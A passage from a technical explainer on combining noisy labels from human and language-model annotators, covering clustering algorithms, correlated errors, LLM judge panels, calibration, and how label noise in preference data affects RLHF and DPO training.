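| Scenes | Action group | Romance group | Thriller group | Science-fiction group |
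|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 95% | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| Romance | 47% | 94% | 51% | 51% |
| Thriller | 45% | 53% | 94% | 78% |
| Science fiction | 81% | 46% | 48% | 94% |

Unlike the sports, three of the four genres have a second or third group that also scores well above guessing. As with the athletes, the table overstates each group's accuracy on its own type.

The algorithms sort the annotators without using the true answers, so comparing their error rates is a fairer test. Kim and colleagues kept a random 40% to 80% of the labels, or 16 to 32 per image, and repeated this 30 times. They compared their algorithms with majority vote, Shah and Yu's algorithm and six others, most of which assume the Dawid–Skene model.

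Of the methods that did not use the items' types, the new algorithm had the lowest error on both datasets. Replacing only the sorting stage of Shah and Yu's algorithm with the semidefinite program improved it considerably, and weighting the other groups' labels improved it further. The algorithm that was given the sport or genre of each image did best by a wide margin, using information that the others lacked but a buyer would often have.

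On the athlete data, the filter for unreliable groups kept only the matched group for each sport in all 30 runs when it had at least 60% of the labels. With 40%, it also kept the baseball group for football photographs in two thirds of the runs, though that group was right only 47% of the time.

On the Netflix data, it was too strict. It kept the matched group every time, and it usually kept the action group for science-fiction scenes, where that group was 81% accurate. But in most runs it dropped the science-fiction group for thrillers, even though that group was 78% accurate, far better than guessing.

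Both datasets favour the method in other ways. The researchers chose images in equal numbers from four clear categories, gave the algorithms the number of types (four), and had long records for every annotator. Many real datasets have none of these advantages.

### When most people label only a few items

In an open crowd, a few people usually do most of the work and the rest label a handful of items each. Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*, address this case by pooling the records of similar annotators. They start from the full Dawid–Skene model but assume that each person has one of a limited number of error profiles, rather than estimating separate error rates for everyone. Ten people who share a profile and have five labels each can then provide as much information about it as one person with 50.

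This model assumes that each annotator has the same profile for all items. It therefore cannot represent a football expert who guesses about baseball, but it needs much less data than a model that can.

Imamura and colleagues compared the Dawid–Skene model with the pooled version on 1,000 simulated yes-or-no items and 100 annotators. Honest annotators were right about 91% of the time and adversarial ones about 9% of the time. When each person labelled 100 items, both methods stayed accurate even when nearly half the annotators were adversarial. When each person labelled only 2 or 10 items, the accuracy of the Dawid–Skene model fell almost to chance, while the pooled version remained much more accurate. The same happened when a few annotators gave most of the labels.

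However, pooling cannot replace missing labels. If 100 people label 2 items each, more than 80% of the 1,000 items get no label. Since 70% of the items have the same true answer, the best any method can do is give that answer to all the unlabelled items. This limits accuracy over the whole dataset to about 74%.

The next table shows error rates on three real datasets. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another in RTE, answered questions about bird species in Bird, and chose one of four breeds in Dog.

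| Dataset | Items | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Up to 10 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 800 | 10 | 8.1% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Bird | 108 | 39 | 24.1% | 15.7% | 11.1% |
| Dog | 807 | 9 | 18.5% | 16.6% | 17.0% |

Pooling labelled only five more birds and seven more pairs of sentences correctly than the Dawid–Skene model did. The Bird result also provides little evidence about annotators who label few items, since all 39 annotators labelled every image.

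The number of profiles affects the error. With only two, the error on the Bird data was 17.6%, higher than for the Dawid–Skene model. Imamura and colleagues suggest choosing the number using a lower bound they derive on the error. The main part of the bound is the uncertainty about the true answers before labeling, minus a term for how well each annotator distinguishes between the answers. A buyer can estimate this part without knowing any true answers. Choosing the number of profiles that minimizes it gave the lowest error in the comparison on all three datasets, including 16.4% on the Dog data.

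This bound is too weak to help choose the number of labels. It never exceeds one wrong item in the whole dataset, and with two possible answers, two annotators who are each 80% accurate are enough to make it negative. It is useful instead for comparing models on the same data.

### Grouping the items instead

The alternative is to group the items by type and treat each annotator individually. Mandal and colleagues do this by modeling items as easy or hard. Their model also covers the running example, for which grouping the annotators has no guarantee.

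They illustrate the value of separating the items with an extreme case. Write an annotator's reliability as 2p−1, and suppose everyone has reliability β on easy items and −β on hard ones. With β = 0.6, all annotators are right 80% of the time on easy items and wrong 80% of the time on hard ones. A vote with one fixed weight per annotator that works on one kind of item fails on the other, so its overall error does not fall towards zero as annotators join. With separate weights, each label multiplies the bound by √(1−β²), which is 0.8 here. (The paper prints √(β(1−β)) at this point, a slip that its own general formula corrects.)

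The example assumes that the buyer knows the types and accuracies. If the buyer had only the labels, a hard item with answer +1 would look exactly like an easy item with answer −1. Mandal and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee by requiring the average annotator to be right more than half the time on both kinds of item.

In the running example, separate weights matter less than this suggests. The buyer could use the ideal weights for hard items on every item, because they also work well on easy ones, where the error is tiny. But the buyer has to know which items are hard before estimating those weights.

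#### How the items separate

The method compares items in the same way as the earlier algorithms compare annotators. Two items are similar if the same people tend to give them the same answer or consistently give them opposite answers. The algorithm puts these similarities into a matrix and computes its principal eigenvector, which contains one number for each item.

The size of this number is in effect the winning margin in a weighted vote on the item, where annotators who tend to side with the consensus get more weight. Easy items have larger margins. In the running example, with many annotators, the number is about 2.4 times as large for an easy item as for a hard one. The algorithm classifies an item as hard if the size of its number is below the average.

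Mandal and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, this sorts every item correctly with high probability if the number of annotators grows like the logarithm of the number of items. Every annotator has to label every item.

With a realistic number of annotators, using the average as the threshold can put many easy items in the "hard" group. If 80% of the items are easy, the average is close to the value for easy items. With 30 annotators in the running example, about a fifth of the easy items would fall below the average by chance, and they would make up nearly half of the "hard" group. The buyer would then overestimate how good the generalists are on hard items.

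#### Estimating each annotator's accuracy

Once the items are in two groups, any method for the Dawid–Skene model can handle each group separately. Mandal and colleagues mainly use the estimator from *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016), which compares annotators in threes. For each pair, it computes the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The expected value of this difference is the product of their reliabilities.

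Three annotators with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% have reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and their pairwise values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. To find the first annotator's reliability, the estimator multiplies the two values that involve this person, divides by the third and takes the square root: √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8. For each annotator, the method uses the two others with the strongest correlation, because dividing by a value near zero would magnify random errors. It works out which annotators are better than a coin flip by assuming that the crowd is better on average.

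Bonald and Combes prove that no estimator can do substantially better than their method in the worst case. The achievable precision depends on the average reliability of the crowd and on the three most informative annotators. The method needs no repeated rounds of estimation, and they note that it can run while labels are still arriving.

#### Results on six datasets

Mandal and colleagues tested their approach on six datasets. On two, RTE and Temp, the estimator made no errors with or without sorting the items. The table shows the error rates on the other four. The last column gives the range of error rates for Kim and colleagues' algorithm for unknown item types, with the number of types set to two, three or four.

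| Dataset | Majority vote | All items together | Items sorted first | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebird | 24.1% | 17.6% | 13.0% | 24.8–44.1% |
| Dog | 26.2% | 13.6% | 12.2% | 34.6–39.4% |
| Duck | 32.6% | 41.0% | 41.7% | 19.9–23.1% |
| HC-TREC | 33.7% | 67.3% | 30.6% | 38.2–48.9% |

Sorting the items helped on three of the four datasets. On Bluebird, the same bird images that Imamura's group used, it corrected five more of the 108 labels. The large gain on HC-TREC is partly misleading, because the error without sorting was 67%. That is worse than a coin flip, which suggests the estimator treated good annotators as bad ones. Reversing all its answers would have given an error of 33%, so most of the improvement comes from avoiding that mistake.

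The researchers also combined the sorting step with two other methods for estimating accuracies. Across all three methods, sorting lowered the error in 9 of 12 comparisons. In one of the other three comparisons, the published error rates show an increase of ten points, but the table lists a gain of zero.

Only Bluebird and HC-TREC are complete sets of real labels. In the other four datasets, most annotators labelled only some of the items. Mandal and colleagues split the items into an easy and a hard half according to how many of the real labels were correct, measured each annotator's accuracy on each half, and used those accuracies to generate the missing labels at random. The artificial labels therefore follow the easy–hard model, which favours methods based on that model.

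The poor results in the last column show the risk of using the specialization model where it may not apply. The algorithm beat majority vote only on the Duck data. The datasets in the table have between 108 and 1,000 items, whereas the theory assumes far more items than annotators, and nothing suggests that their annotators specialize in different subjects. The assumed number of types also made a large difference. On Bluebird, changing it from two to three raised the error from 25% to 44%.

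## What happens when annotators make the same mistakes

The bounds and the clustering algorithms assume that annotators make mistakes independently, given their types and the item's type. A photograph of a grey-haired athlete who is 25 breaks this assumption. Most people will say the athlete is over 30, and asking more people won't help.

With or without independence, the error of the maximum-likelihood rule is at most half the sum, over all patterns of labels, of

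√(probability of the pattern if the truth is +1 × its probability if the truth is −1).

If the labels are independent, this sum splits into a product with one factor b(p) for each annotator, so it shrinks exponentially in the number of labels. Otherwise it may not shrink at all. For example, if everyone copies the first annotator, only two patterns are possible, and the sum equals b(p) for any number of labels.

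*Odds Law* (2026) shows that as the number of labels per item, n, grows, the error of a majority vote levels off at the share of items that most annotators get wrong, rather than falling to zero. The result assumes that each item has its own accuracy, which is the chance that a random annotator labels it correctly, and that the labels are independent given this accuracy. With many labels, the majority is almost always right on items with an accuracy above 1/2 and almost always wrong on items below 1/2.

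### Items that mislead most people

Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on 95% of the items and right 20% of the time on the other 5%. Their average accuracy is 77%. The table compares majority vote on this dataset and on one where accuracy is 77% on every item.

| Labels per item | Error with 5% misleading items | Error if all items are alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 14.4% | 13.4% |
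| 9 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| 21 | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| No limit | 5% | 0% |

With three labels per item, the buyer would hardly notice the difference between the actual error and the error expected from the average accuracy, but with 21 labels the actual error is about 16 times as high as expected.

No other way of counting the votes would do better than siding with the majority here. About 80% of annotators answer −1 both on an ordinary item whose true answer is −1 and on a misleading item whose true answer is +1, and ordinary items are 19 times as common.

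Human annotators can make the same mistakes because of the mix of items they see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1% of those cells on average. With majority voting, the miss rate rose as the number of votes increased from one to seven. When the proportion was less extreme, adding votes reduced both misses and false positives.

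Annotators sometimes make the same mistake because of the item itself. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes crowdsourced fact-checking in which some statements were consistently among the most misjudged. Apart from errors by people who answered at random, mistakes seemed to depend on the specific statement.

### How many independent labels a crowd is worth

Researchers often summarise shared mistakes by the average correlation r between two annotators' errors. (In earlier sections, r was a number of items.) If n annotators with accuracy p are independent, the share of correct labels has variance p(1−p)/n. Correlation between each pair multiplies this variance by 1 + (n−1)r. The same variance would result from

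n/(1 + (n−1)r)

independent labels, which is called the effective number of labels. It can never exceed 1/r. With r = 0.1, nine labels are worth 5 independent ones, 100 are worth 9.2 and 1,000 are worth 9.9.

This formula describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is wrong. The value of r is about 0.1 both in the dataset with misleading items and in one where annotators are 90% accurate on half the items and 64% accurate on the other half. Average accuracy is 77% in both. But with 67 labels per item, majority vote has an error of 5% on the first dataset and about 0.5% on the second, where it keeps falling as labels are added. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) makes the same point in a review of earlier theorems about majority voting. It also cites a 2017 result by Pivato that large crowds can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters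 becomes small as the crowd grows.

Another common model gives each annotator a score that combines a shared component with individual noise. The annotator is wrong when the score falls below a threshold. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* uses this model for the errors of language models because it separates each model's accuracy from its dependence on the others. If the scores have correlation ρ, the error of majority vote levels off at

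Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For annotators with 80% accuracy, this limit is 0.4% if ρ = 0.1 and 11.7% if ρ = 0.5. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies the formula to correlations measured between open-weight language models from different families. For most pairs, between 21% and 90% of a single model's error would remain with an unlimited number of models. At 80% accuracy, that is an error of 4% to 18%.

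### Annotators who are usually wrong

An annotator who is usually wrong does no harm if the buyer knows this and reverses the labels. But a buyer who doesn't know the annotators' accuracies can't tell from the labels alone whether they need reversing. An explanation of the data consists of a true answer for each item and an accuracy p for each annotator. Reversing every answer and replacing every p with 1−p gives a second explanation under which the observed labels are equally probable. If both answers are equally common, the data favour neither explanation, however many labels the buyer collects.

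The usual solution is to assume that the crowd as a whole is better than chance. Sevüktekin and Singer (2023), in *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation*, estimate an annotator's accuracy from how often they agree with the majority of the others. If that majority is right 90% of the time, an annotator who is 80% accurate agrees with it 74% of the time, and one who is 20% accurate agrees 26% of the time. These estimates are too close to 50%, but they correctly show which annotator is better than chance. If the majority is right only 10% of the time, the two rates are swapped, and the buyer would trust the wrong person.

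A few gold-standard items can also show whether the combined labels are mostly right or mostly wrong. Suppose the labels are either 90% or 10% accurate. If they match the known answers on all three items checked, the evidence favours 90% by 729 to one. But if annotators may be mostly wrong on one type of item and mostly right on another, the buyer needs known answers for each type.

Known answers can also correct a bias that everyone shares. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform for labelling medical images, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. When the gold-standard items had the same proportion of cancerous cells, majority votes over nine yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other participants gave probabilities, and the researchers adjusted each person's probabilities using that person's answers on the gold-standard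 items. Averages of nine adjusted probabilities still missed about 55% of the cancerous cells. Also adjusting the averages in the same way reduced the misses to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the healthy cells.

The second adjustment worked because the averages were consistently too low. In one example, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Showing people more cancerous cells among the gold-standard items also reduced misses but increased false alarms.

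### Language models as annotators

Many buyers now use language models to label items or to judge which of two answers is better. A panel of models is cheap to assemble, but the models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap for nine models from seven families, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of weaker and stronger models. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same measure for a panel that checks online shopping labels.

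| Panel | Labels per item | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, which of two answers is better | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, shopping data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

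On the sentence task, Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. If the models had made errors independently at the same rates, the panel would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same kinds of items are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This comparison probably favors the humans, because the "correct" answer is the majority vote of 100 people from the same crowd. If an item misleads most people, their shared mistake counts as the correct answer, and any model that avoids it is marked wrong. Many of the items are also ambiguous, so people may disagree about them without anyone making a mistake. However, the models' errors were strongly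 correlated on the second task too, and its answers don't come from this crowd.

More accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The three strong models in the last row of the table were 92% accurate on average, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

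The evidence is mixed on whether models from different companies make a better panel. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models in different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Hossain and colleagues found practically no difference between companies among the strongest models. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all eleven was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three models in the table.

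A panel can still do better than each of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the votes did not show which model was right.

Shared mistakes can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and had ten models vote on each pair. For one category of questions, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the draws, while a test that treated each pair as one observation found one in 52%.

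### Combining labels that depend on one another

Estimating each model's accuracy does little to solve the problem. On Kohli's sentence task, the Dawid–Skene model was 70.7% accurate, slightly worse than majority vote. Weighting the models by their accuracy on items with known answers raised accuracy only to 72.2%. A third method, which also used the correlations to set the weights, helped on one dataset but did worse than majority vote on another.

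*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models each pair of annotators. Its Ising model, a type of model from physics, includes a number for each pair that describes how strongly their votes tend to agree. If these numbers are the same whichever answer is true, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the dependence. If they differ, the best rule also depends on which pairs voted the same way.

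Suppose that annotators vote almost independently when the true answer is −1 but follow one another when it is +1. On +1 items, nearly all of them usually vote +1, but occasionally nearly all vote −1. A rule that assumes independence answers −1 in those cases, so its error does not go to zero as annotators are added. But if only +1 items produce votes this lopsided, the best rule is to answer +1 whichever way the vote went. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the error then tends to zero.

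They also tested the method on six language models, fitting it without the true answers. The table shows the accuracy of the combined labels.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Six annotators form only 15 pairs, and here each pair had labelled up to 3,000 of the same items. A crowd of 50 people forms 1,225 pairs, most of which may share few items. The method therefore suits a fixed panel of models better than an open crowd.

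Hossain and colleagues instead keep the majority label and use the correlations to decide which items to trust. If all pairs are equally correlated, their score for an item is the square root of the effective number of votes for the winning answer. This works well when most models share the same mistakes. When only a small group shares a weakness, counting the winning answer's supporters outside that group works better. The researchers suggest choosing between the methods using a small set of items whose answers are known. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, this procedure chose plain majority vote every time.

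### The probability attached to a combined label

Many methods also give a probability that the combined label is right. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the labels with a stated probability of 80% are correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration on 39 datasets with human labels and found that majority vote tends to be underconfident and the Dawid–Skene model overconfident.

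Under majority vote, the probability assigned to the winning answer is its share of the votes. If ten independent annotators with 80% accuracy split seven to three, this share is 70%, but the odds that the majority is right are 256 to one. With more annotators, the share settles near their average accuracy, while the majority becomes almost certain to be right.

Shared mistakes make a method overconfident if it assumes that annotators err independently. In the dataset with 5% misleading items, when nine annotators all agree, the odds that they are right are 19 to one. A Dawid–Skene model that uses their average accuracy of 77% would put the odds at about 53,000 to one. Singer, Arab and colleagues do not show that shared mistakes made the model overconfident on real data, since their theory assumes independent errors. Poor estimates of the annotators' accuracies could also be responsible.

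Across the 39 datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.0 percentage points for majority vote and 13.6 for Dawid–Skene. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and ten labels per item, the gap for Dawid–Skene was 5.4 points, while the gap for majority vote was no smaller than its average across all 39.

A buyer with some known answers can reduce the gap by temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. Across all 39 datasets, this reduced the gap to 5.9 points for Dawid–Skene but only to 10.6 for majority vote. Averaging the probabilities from both methods before scaling reduced the gap for majority vote further, to 8.5 points.

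When eleven language models labelled the RTE sentence pairs, majority vote was well calibrated, with a calibration gap of less than 2 points, compared with about 17 for human labels on the same items. Shared mistakes may explain this, because they make a large majority weaker evidence than it would be among independent annotators. Temperature scaling increased the models' gap to about 12 points, so a buyer should check the adjustment on known answers that were not used to fit it.

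Even when it works, temperature scaling changes the stated confidence but not the label. In the dataset with misleading items, it could lower the confidence in unanimous labels to about 95%, but the buyer still wouldn't know which 5% were wrong.

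## What the bounds say about preference labels used to train AI models

After a language model has learned to continue text, developers of AI assistants pay people to label which of two answers to a prompt is better. They then train the model further to make it more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this approach at OpenAI to improve summaries of posts from the website Reddit. They trained a reward model, a second network that gives each summary a score r. When a person chose summary A over summary B, the loss for that comparison was

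−ln σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The loss is close to zero if A scores far above B and grows as A falls further below B. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to write high-scoring summaries, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does not use a separate reward model. It minimizes the same loss but replaces r(A) with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability under the new model to its probability under the original.

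Either way, each comparison is an item with a yes-or-no label, +1 if the first answer is better and −1 if the second is. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats both kinds of training as binary classification.

### Which assumptions carry over

The assumption that +1 and −1 are equally common is easy to satisfy, because the developer decides which answer to show first. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected. The average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so majority vote needs no adjustment toward either label.

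Accuracy may also depend on the type of annotator and the type of item. For example, a programmer might judge code well but Korean prose badly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement.

The loss function comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks the better of two answers with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference in quality. Accuracy therefore varies between pairs, from 73% when Δ = 1 to 95% when Δ = 3, and the log-odds weight of a vote is Δ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common extension that multiplies Δ by a separate factor for each annotator. Like the difficulty scores that Kim and colleagues criticised, this extension ranks annotators in the same order on every item.

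Even a single reliability score per annotator can be hard to estimate from yes-or-no labels. *REALM* (2026) estimated these scores without known answers and ranked the annotators correctly on every dataset. But on a dataset with only two possible answers, it estimated the most reliable annotator's score at 0.28, when the true value was 0.9.

The assumption that labels are independent is more doubtful. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that annotators as a group tend to favour longer answers. If the longer answer is not the better one, additional labels will repeat the mistake.

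The most doubtful assumption is that a true answer exists. People can be right or wrong about which summary misstates a post, but the choice between two poems may be purely a matter of taste. The next calculations assume a true answer.

### From agreement to accuracy

Developers seldom know the true answers, so they report how often two people make the same choice. For independent errors and mean accuracy p, the formula for how often two annotators agree becomes

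a = ½ + ½(2p−1)², so p = ½ + ½√(2a−1).

An agreement rate of 73% therefore implies 84% accuracy, and 63% implies 75.5%. If everyone is equally accurate, the Bhattacharyya coefficient is √(2(1−a)), which depends only on the disagreement rate, 1−a. The table gives exact counts for majority vote, with the bound in the last column.

| Agreement | Accuracy | Error with 3 labels | Labels for 5% error | Labels for 1% error | Bound for 1% error |
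|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 18.7% | 13 | 25 | 42 |
| 63% | 75.5% | 15.1% | 9 | 19 | 31 |
| 73% | 84% | 6.9% | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| 80% | 89% | 3.5% | 3 | 7 | 11 |

These counts are too low if some items are harder than others. In the running example with easy and hard items, two random annotators agree 74% of the time. The easy items keep this agreement rate high, so the conversion gives only nine labels for a 1% error, while majority vote needs 33.

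Even for a single item type, the agreement rate gives only the annotators' mean accuracy. When two annotators with accuracies p and p′ are drawn independently, the average of (2p−1)(2p′−1) is the square of the average margin, however widely the accuracies vary. The exponent for a buyer who knows the annotators' types also depends on how the accuracies vary. With 63% agreement, every annotator could be 75.5% accurate, or 51% of them could be perfect while the rest guess. Majority vote needs 19 labels for a 1% error in both cases, but a buyer who can recognise the perfect annotators needs only 6 in the second case.

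Developers could measure the variation by asking people to judge the same pair twice. If the two errors are independent, people repeat their choice with an average probability of ½ + ½κ, where κ is the collective quality, the average of (2p−1)². People would repeat their choice 63% of the time in the first crowd and 75.5% in the second. This method overestimates κ if people remember their earlier choice or misread the pair the same way both times.

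Stiennon and colleagues found that, on comparisons with enough labels, single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time and the most common of three labels matched them 77% of the time. A simple model with independent errors and equally accurate people would give 78%. The result fits that model but hardly narrows down the number of labels needed. In the running example, the same test would give 79%, only one point below the simple model's figure, even though reaching a 1% error takes 33 labels instead of the nine needed under that model.

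### How many labels developers collect

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. They drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool so they could measure agreement.

Other developers have reported agreement rates. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared annotators who supplied training data with a separate group who did not. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared crowdworkers with the company's researchers. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked about helpfulness and safety separately and in one combined question. In *GDPval* (2025), experts spent over an hour on each comparison of work from their own occupation.

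| Source | Who or what | Agreement | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators | 72% | 83% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Training group | 72.6% | 84% |
| Same | Separate group | 77.3% | 87% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 75.5% |
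| *Safe RLHF* | Combined question | 61.7% | 74% |
| Same | Helpfulness only | 69.0% | 81% |
| Same | Safety only | 66.5% | 79% |
| *GDPval* | Occupational experts | 71% | 82% |

The 75.5% assumes that researchers and crowdworkers are equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would be right only 66% of the time. The *Safe RLHF* figures show how much the number of labels needed depends on the question asked. Reaching a 5% error rate would take 11 labels for the combined question and 7 for each of the two separate ones. Asking separately would take three more labels in total, but it would produce two final labels per item instead of one.

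Recent public datasets often have several labels per comparison. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected three to five. They also matched annotators to items, requiring a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for other languages. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used the majority judgment of at least three people for each pair of research reports. At 73% agreement, about 7% of majority labels from three people would be wrong.

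One label per comparison still seems to be common. The MultiPref dataset has four labels for each pair, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, but *ResponseRank* (2025) used only one label per pair, chosen at random, to imitate typical training data.

Developers also still train models on human choices, even as they turn to other sources. *RightDiff* (2026) combined the NVIDIA data with pairs made by adding bugs to working programs, so that the better answer was known from the start. Anthropic uses data-work platforms to find people for "preference selection", according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies.

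Published agreement rates can be misleading if the developer has filtered the labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most on each comparison and dropped comparisons where even those three differed widely. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But with five yes-or-no labels, at least three are always the same, so keeping the three that agree most would produce perfect agreement even if annotators answered at random. NVIDIA's six-point scale reduces this effect, but the filtered figure still can't be converted into accuracy.

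Finding annotator types from the labels alone would be difficult with these data. More than 6,400 people contributed to the NVIDIA dataset, so with three to five labels per comparison, each person gave about 19 to 32 labels on average, whereas Kim and colleagues' simulation used 200 shared items. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset better suited to comparing people. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations.

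### How wrong labels affect the trained model

A wrong label does not necessarily make the trained model wrong, because the model also learns from similar comparisons. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, reversed a chosen share of them, and used DPO to train a smaller language model on the resulting labels. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the original model's.

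When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of wrong labels reduced the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%.

This helps explain why developers can manage with one label per comparison. About 25% of single labels are wrong at 63% agreement, and about 16% at 73% agreement. Both error rates are in the range where the win rate falls slowly. With three labels, they drop to 15% and 7%. By these results, tripling the labels on the same comparisons would raise the win rate by less than ten points.

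Wang, Liu and colleagues reversed labels in two real datasets and tried to correct for the errors. Suppose Δ is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other, and η is the assumed share of wrong labels. Their loss is

−ln((e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)), where a = η/(1−η).

With a = 0, this is the usual loss. The usual loss is steepest where the model gives a label a very low probability, although such labels are especially likely to be wrong. The corrected loss levels off there, so these labels have little influence on training.

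The table shows win rates, as judged by GPT-5, for a language model with 3 billion parameters. For the two reward-model rows, the researchers generated 20 answers and used the one with the highest score.

| Method | Dialogue: 0% / 20% / 40% reversed | Summaries: 0% / 20% / 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, usual loss | 80.0 / 78.3 / 69.7 | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1 |
| Reward model, corrected loss | 81.4 / 78.9 / 72.6 | 82.8 / 83.2 / 77.5 |
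| DPO, usual loss | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| DPO, corrected loss | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |

The original labels contain mistakes, so the total error rates are higher than those in the column headings. If 25% of the original dialogue labels were wrong, reversing 40% at random would leave 45% wrong. The corrected loss also assumes that one answer in each pair is truly better for everyone, so it counts a minority's different but consistent taste as a source of errors.

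#### Errors on close pairs

Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that the usual test of a reward model, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, can miss the damage from wrong labels. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered that share by only 0.9 points. But the average score difference between the preferred and rejected answers fell by half when a small model was trained with 16% of the labels wrong, and when a larger one was trained with 33% wrong.

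The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. This seems to contradict Gao, Alon and Metzler, who found that errors concentrated on close pairs were no worse than random errors. A likely explanation is that the labels on their close pairs were nearly coin flips, while Wu reversed every label in the group, so the errors could not cancel out.

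*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) found a similar problem with label errors that depend on answer length. When 20% or more of the labels were reversed in this way, a training method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO.

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal these errors. In an experiment with 50 people, Wu sometimes showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them to justify the choice. The participants did not notice 91% of these swaps.

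#### Removing weaker annotators

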